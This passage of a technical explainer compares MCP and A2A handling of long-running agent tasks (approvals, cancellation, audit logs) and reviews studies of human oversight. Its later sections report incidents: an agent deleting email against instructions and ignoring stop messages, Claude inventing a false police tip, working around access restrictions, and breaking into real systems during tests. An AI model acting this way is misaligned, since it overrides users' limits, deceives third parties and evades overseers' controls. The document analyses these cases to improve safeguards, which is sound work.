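          "message": "Repository 10 contains payment code. Change it?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "approve": { "type": "boolean" } },
            "required": ["approve"]
          }
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The question is an elicitation, a request for information or a decision that the server sends to the user through the client. The host shows it as a form. The user approves at minute 101, and the host replies with `tasks/update`:

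```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 48,
  "method": "tasks/update",
  "params": {
    "taskId": "b7c1f0d4-52e9-4a6b-9d3e-81f6a2c05e77",
    "inputResponses": {
      "approve-repo-10": {
        "action": "accept",
        "content": { "approve": true }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

Here `accept` means only that the user submitted the form. If the user submits "no", the response is still `accept`, but with `approve` set to false. A server that checks only for `accept` would change the payment code even though the user had refused.

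The remaining 31 repositories take 139.5 minutes, so the migration ends at minute 240.5 instead of minute 180. But in this case the delay means that only nine repositories, instead of 22, contain the mistake when the user returns, and the form gives the user a reason to look at the job again before it continues.

The server could instead leave repository 10 until last. It would then ask the user at minute 175.5, over an hour after they return, and finish at about minute 181. But 22 repositories would contain the mistake by minute 100. As with lost connections, the better choice depends on how hard the changes are to undo.

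The extension has no field for a deadline or a default answer. If the server intends to skip repository 10 after two hours without a reply, it can say so only in the text of the question. If the server keeps waiting instead, this task's 24-hour TTL will eventually run out, and the server may then mark the whole migration as failed.

### Repeated prompts and conflicting answers

Each `tasks/get` response contains every question that is still open. If the user takes five minutes to decide, a host that polls once a minute receives the same question about five more times. The key, `approve-repo-10`, lets the host recognise the repeats. The server must not reuse a key for a different question within one task, so the host should show the question for each key only once.

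The user may also see a question again after answering it. The server may acknowledge `tasks/update` before it changes the task's status, so the next check may still show `input_required`. The host should therefore remember the keys it has handled until the task ends, and save them to disk with the task ID so that the form doesn't reappear after a restart.

Keys don't prevent two people from answering the same question. Suppose the supervisor and the user both have the form open. The supervisor refuses at minute 101, and the user approves ten seconds later. Under the Model Context Protocol rules, the server should ignore the user's answer because the question is already settled. But a successful `tasks/update` returns an empty result, so the user's application may receive the same acknowledgement as the supervisor's, and the user would then think repository 10 is going ahead.

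Mindgard recommends rejecting late answers instead of ignoring them. Rejection would alert the user here, but it would also produce a confusing error when a client resends an answer because the first acknowledgement got lost. The server could accept exact repeats and report any other late answer as a conflict. At the least, it should put the outcome in the status message, for example "Skipping repository 10, declined at 10:41".

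In A2A, by contrast, the reply to a question is an ordinary message, and an agent may accept further messages while it works. The user's late approval could therefore reach the agent as a new instruction, which the agent would have to reconcile with the supervisor's refusal.

An approval in MCP is also weak proof that the right person agreed. On a server that checks only task IDs, someone who found the ID in a log could approve the change to the payment code. A server that also checks accounts can tell which account sent the reply, but not whether a person read the form. The official guide tells clients to present input requests to "the user or model", so a careless developer might let the model fill in an approval meant for a person.

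For sensitive matters such as payments, the server can send the user to a web page, ask them to log in, and collect the answer there. SEP-1036, which the Model Context Protocol list of proposals marks as final, covers this kind of question. Users also need protection, because a malicious server could use a form to trick them into revealing passwords. Chang and McCaffrey require hosts to treat a question from a task as cautiously as any other question from a server.

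### Asking before the work starts

The best time to ask about repository 10 is minute 0, while the user is still at the laptop. The server can do this with Multi Round-Trip Requests (SEP-2322), in which the client repeats an ordinary call with the user's answer attached. Chang and McCaffrey recommend that a server get answers to all such questions before it creates a task.

In the example, asking one question at minute 0 would have saved an hour. Asking early works only for questions the server can identify before the work starts. It can look up which repositories contain payment code, but it may not detect that repository 12 relies on the old library until it reaches that repository.

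The two exchanges are easy to confuse because both use the name `input_required`. Before a task starts, `input_required` is a result type, and the client replies by repeating the tool call. During a task, it is a status, and the client replies with `tasks/update`. A client that repeated the tool call at minute 101 could start a second migration. The two exchanges also have separate keys, so a question during the task can have the same key as an earlier one, and a host that stores keys should keep a list for each exchange.

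### Two kinds of pause in A2A

A2A divides these pauses by what the agent needs:

| | When it happens | How the client replies |
|---|---|---|
| MCP, SEP-2322 | Before the task exists | Repeats the tool call with the answer |
| MCP, `input_required` | During the task | Sends `tasks/update` |
| A2A, input required | During the task | Sends a message with the task ID |
| A2A, auth required | During the task | Usually arranges permission outside A2A |

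In the input-required state, the agent's question and the user's reply are both messages. A user can answer "yes, but leave the tests alone", which a yes-or-no form wouldn't allow. The agent then has to interpret the reply correctly.

Approval for repository 10 would fit better under auth required, because the A2A Protocol specification uses that state for human approval of destructive actions as well as for missing logins. The agent must explain what it needs, unless the two sides have already agreed on the details. The permission normally reaches the agent by another route, such as a login page or the company's approval system, so that other agents along the way can't copy it. The agent may then resume at once without telling the client, so a client that isn't polling or listening could keep showing a request that someone has already granted.

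Requests can also travel up a chain of agents. Suppose the user's application gave the job to a coordinating agent, which passed it to a migration agent. When the migration agent needs approval, it pauses its task. The coordinator can then pause its own task, and the request reaches the user. MCP's extension has no equivalent, so a server that calls another server needs its own code to pass the request on.

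Each agent in an A2A chain writes its own explanation, so the user may be reading a paraphrase of a paraphrase. AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents, argues that the person approving an action needs to see both their original goal and the exact action proposed. For example, a user who has forgotten asking for a migration won't understand the question "Change repository 10?", and a user who sees only the original goal won't know that the change involves payment code.

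The working draft of the A2A specification, which AGNTCY quotes, doesn't specify what a permission covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. An agent can't assume that permission for one step applies to later messages on the same task. If repository 17 also contains payment code, the approval for repository 10 doesn't automatically cover it. The agent's developer, the issuer of the permission or an extension to A2A has to set these rules.

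AGNTCY suggests a signed permission that names the action, the target, the task and an expiry time, but acknowledges that its software doesn't issue one yet. AGNTCY has an interest in the problem because it would supply part of the solution, but the draft's wording supports its description of the gap. Until such permissions exist, a developer can put the limits in the question, for example "Change repository 10 only, within the next hour?"

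### Records to keep

If an auditor asks six months later who approved the change to the payment code, the MCP task won't show it. The task has no field for who created it, who responded to its requests for input or who cancelled it. Each new status replaces the previous one, and the server may have deleted the whole record a day after the migration began.

The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol advised servers to keep audit logs of when a task was created, when it finished and when anyone retrieved it, with the caller's identity if they had it. It also advised servers to watch for suspicious patterns, such as many failed lookups, and clients to log the events in a task's life. The advice to servers didn't specifically mention logging answers to questions or cancel requests, which an auditor would probably ask about first.

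The 2026 extension has no advice on audit logs. A2A's message history is no substitute, since the agent chooses what to keep. An organisation that has to account for its agents' work should therefore keep these records itself:

- who started the job, from which application, on which server and with what arguments
- each status change and message, with the time
- each question exactly as the person saw it, the answer, and the account that gave it
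- each cancel request, with the task's status before and after
- the final result, copied before the TTL runs out
- what changed, taken from the affected system and not only from the server's report

The user's application can't collect all of this, because it was asleep from minute 40 to minute 100 and received none of the messages from that hour. The records have to come from a machine that stays on, such as the server or a gateway in front of it. If another company runs the server, the customer should either get access to the server's logs written into the contract or run its own program that polls every task.

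The logs of the host, the server and any build system also need a shared identifier so that an auditor can match their entries. SEP-414, a Model Context Protocol proposal, documents how to pass along a trace context from OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for following one operation through several programs. Using the task ID is riskier, because on some servers anyone who has the ID can still access the task. A log can instead store a hash of the ID, a code computed from it that lets an auditor match entries without giving anyone access to the task.

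## What is known about people watching and stopping agents

Audit records and stop buttons only help if people read the records and press the buttons in time. The most detailed measurements of how people supervise agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some of these interactions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the company can follow a session from start to finish. The rest are individual tool calls by agents customers built on Claude, which Anthropic can't reliably link into sessions.

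### How often people step in

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in one turn, which lasts until the agent finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median turn takes about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened slightly.

A three-hour migration is far outside that range, so these figures mostly describe people at a keyboard waiting for something that will end within a minute. Even a 45-minute turn may consist entirely of short tool calls, hundreds of them.

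Within those limits, people supervise differently as they gain experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Claude Code asks permission for each action by default. New users mostly supervise it by answering those prompts, while experienced users more often let it run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic interprets the higher interruption rate as a sign that experienced users are still watching. That's plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The figures also don't measure how many of the 91% of turns that experienced users didn't interrupt went well and how many went wrong while nobody was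 watching.

Claude also sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, as a user would after noticing a mistake in the migration's instructions. In another 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Better progress reports might prevent some of these interruptions, because a user who can see that repository 9 is under way has less reason to give up on the job.

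The study counts interruptions but doesn't check whether the work stopped. In Khan's tests of agent frameworks, tools made changes after a cancel had apparently taken effect, which suggests that work sometimes continues after an interruption.

Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 11% of its stops are to get approval before acting. But a remote migration tool is usually ordinary code, which will ask about the payment repository only if its developer wrote that question in advance. An agent that hands its work to such a tool may therefore lose one of the more common checks on its actions.

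Anthropic had Claude assess 998,481 tool calls made by customers' own agents. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and this share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. These figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, made 80% of the calls. About 8,000 calls (0.8%) looked irreversible.

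All of this evidence comes from one company's models, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can test the output before they use it. Someone supervising an agent that pays invoices has less chance to catch a mistake afterwards.

### Do approval prompts work?

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This figure isn't enough to show that people click without reading, since a careful user would approve even more if 95% of the requests were harmless. A better test would be to plant harmful requests among the ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones people refuse.

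The developer Willison thinks confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safer. He prefers Claude Code's auto mode, in which software decides which actions can go ahead, but points out that it would still have allowed the action in 11% of cases.

Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The company sells the agent, so it benefits from looser rules, and its study didn't compare how much damage occurred under each style of supervision. But the argument applies to the 40 repositories. The user would have to stay at the laptop for three hours to answer 40 prompts, one every four and a half minutes, and probably wouldn't be reading them carefully by the thirtieth. The user would probably answer more carefully if asked only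 one question, about the repository with the payment code.

### Longer jobs, and several at once

Agents have become more capable since Anthropic collected its data. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often coding agents complete research tasks without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
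|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These aren't running times, since an agent may finish a four-hour task in minutes. More than half of these tasks still either failed or needed a person. The share that succeeded without a person depends heavily on the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves a model to its users. A person who gets used to agents monitoring training runs may trust them too much to write serving code.

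OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. This divides their attention. Suppose a user has five migrations running and checks one every ten minutes, in turn. The user then sees each migration every 50 minutes, so a visible problem goes unnoticed for 25 minutes on average, long enough for the server to change five or six more repositories. If the user had only one migration to check every ten minutes, the average delay would be five minutes.

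A host could reduce this delay by showing all running tasks on one screen and highlighting any that changed unexpectedly. If it started all the tasks itself, it doesn't need `tasks/list`, because it already has their IDs.

### What product audits can show

Usage data describes what people do with the controls they have, and product audits can show which controls are offered. One such audit, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers the technical and safety features of 30 prominent agents and describes the field as inconsistently documented.

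The AI Agent Index also rates how independently agents work, with higher levels meaning less human involvement. Chat agents are at levels 1 to 3, and browser agents are at levels 4 to 5, where people have limited opportunity to intervene. Enterprise agents are at levels 1 to 2 while a company is designing them, but at levels 3 to 5 once they are in use. A company that tests its stop button during design therefore tests it with someone present, but may later rely on it when nobody is watching the agent.

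The Index covers 30 products using public information and correspondence with developers. This is reasonable for a survey of that size, but it can't establish whether pressing a stop button that a company describes actually stops the work. For example, under MCP's tasks extension, a server can support `tasks/cancel`, document it accurately and ignore every cancellation request. To test whether cancellation works, an auditor would have to start a job that makes harmless changes, cancel it and count the changes that follow.

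### An agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the agent OpenClaw to her email. It ran on a Mac mini and took instructions from her phone. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails anyway. She sent it messages to stop, which had no effect, and then ran to the Mac mini.

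Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, Goldman (2026) reports that it deleted the entire inbox, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that it tried to delete emails. The accounts agree on how the incident ended. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a screenshot in which Yue tells the agent that she couldn't stop it until she had "killed all the processes on the host".

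Yue says the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, when the software shortened the older part of a conversation that had grown too long. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger, and the test probably never ran long enough to trigger compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that she had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but wasn't sure she had found them all.

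Yue was paying attention and noticed the problem as it happened. She called it a "rookie mistake", but the application seems mostly at fault. It stored a safety rule in text that it might later shorten, and her only way to stop the agent from her phone was to send it another message. A stop button should end the loop that runs the model, without relying on the model to read and obey a message.

A stricter cancellation rule in MCP or A2A probably wouldn't have saved the emails. If an agent deletes emails one at a time, each tool call finishes too quickly to cancel, and the agent goes on to the next one. If it had deleted the whole inbox in one long call, a cancel request could have helped, but only if the application sent one when she typed "stop".

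It would have helped more if the mail server had refused to delete anything until a person approved it on a form. Compaction couldn't have removed that check, because it wouldn't have been in the conversation. The host would have to show the form to Yue instead of letting the model fill it in, and MCP's guidance doesn't clearly require that. A simpler option would have been to give the agent permission to read her email but not delete it, since she had only asked for suggestions.

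### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the model made up an eyewitness account and submitted it.

Anthropic found the false tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police hadn't known about the tip because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The spam filter was therefore the only safeguard that worked, and it probably wasn't designed for AI agents.

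The model was at fault for inventing evidence, but the test was also badly designed. It gave a model live forms on other people's websites and relied on an instruction to prevent harm. If the instruction ruled out only "destructive" submissions, as Novaknown's headline suggests, it was too vague, since a false tip doesn't delete or break anything.

A pause for approval before the model submitted any form could have prevented the tip. Better rules on listing, progress or cancellation would have made no difference, because filling in a form takes seconds. A supervisor polling once a minute would usually have seen the tip only after the model had sent it, when cancelling could not undo it. The tip was recorded in Anthropic's own logs, but nobody found it for ten weeks. An automatic alert on form submissions would at least have shortened that delay.

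The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic didn't give the number of incidents or the share of test runs affected, so the cases can't show how common such behaviour is.

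Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. If the user cancels the migration task but leaves the agent running with its original goal, a persistent model might treat the cancellation as another obstacle and start updating the repositories with a different tool. The host should tell the model that the user stopped the work on purpose, and block further changes until the user asks for them.

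### Break-ins that took months to find

Anthropic found some more serious incidents even later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the models were online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

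Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. The search missed a set of transcripts, and the company found the fourth case only in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. That break-in had gone unnoticed since January.

The company then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases and no others that were as serious. People couldn't have done this by hand, since reading the flagged transcripts alone would take about 77 years of full-time work at one minute each.

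The failure was in how the companies set up the tests and how long it took anyone to check what had happened. The protocol wasn't the problem here either. A complete list of running tasks would have included these tests, but they would have looked like all the others unless the list also showed that they had internet access.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a real-time monitor. If a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This works much better for fast actions, because the person doesn't have to notice anything before the work stops. The monitor can still miss things. According to Rijo, Anthropic says its new tooling blocked every case in the October report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. The company is keeping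 live internet access off in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that the tooling is reliable.

### Noticing a mistake and stopping the work

The incidents involve two delays, the time it takes a person to notice a problem and the time from then until the work stops. Yue noticed quickly but couldn't stop the agent remotely. In the false tip incident, the harmful action had ended long before anyone noticed it.

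Both delays matter for the 40 repositories. Suppose the instructions contain a mistake from the start, and the user sends a cancel request as soon as they notice. This is how many repositories end up with the mistake:

| | User notices at minute 10 | User notices at minute 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker checks for a cancel after every repository | 3 | 23 |
| Worker never checks | 40 | 40 |

Noticing 90 minutes earlier saves 20 repositories if the worker acts on cancel requests, but none if it ignores them, unless the user can cut off the server's access. A protocol can improve the outcome in the first case by making it easier to find a task and see what it has changed. To improve the second, it would have to require servers to act on cancel requests, and developers would have to comply.

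Neither Anthropic's usage study nor the incident reports compare protocol designs. They therefore can't show whether people stop work sooner with A2A's task list than with MCP's saved IDs, or whether a bare acknowledgement misleads fewer users than an early "cancelled" status.

A fairly cheap experiment could test this. Researchers could give several hundred people the same migration with the same planted mistake, and randomly assign each person to one of the designs. Some would stay at the laptop and others would leave and come back. The researchers would record when each person noticed the mistake, when they asked the server to stop, and when the last repository changed, taking that last time from the repositories rather than the task's status. They would then ask each person how many repositories they thought were affected.
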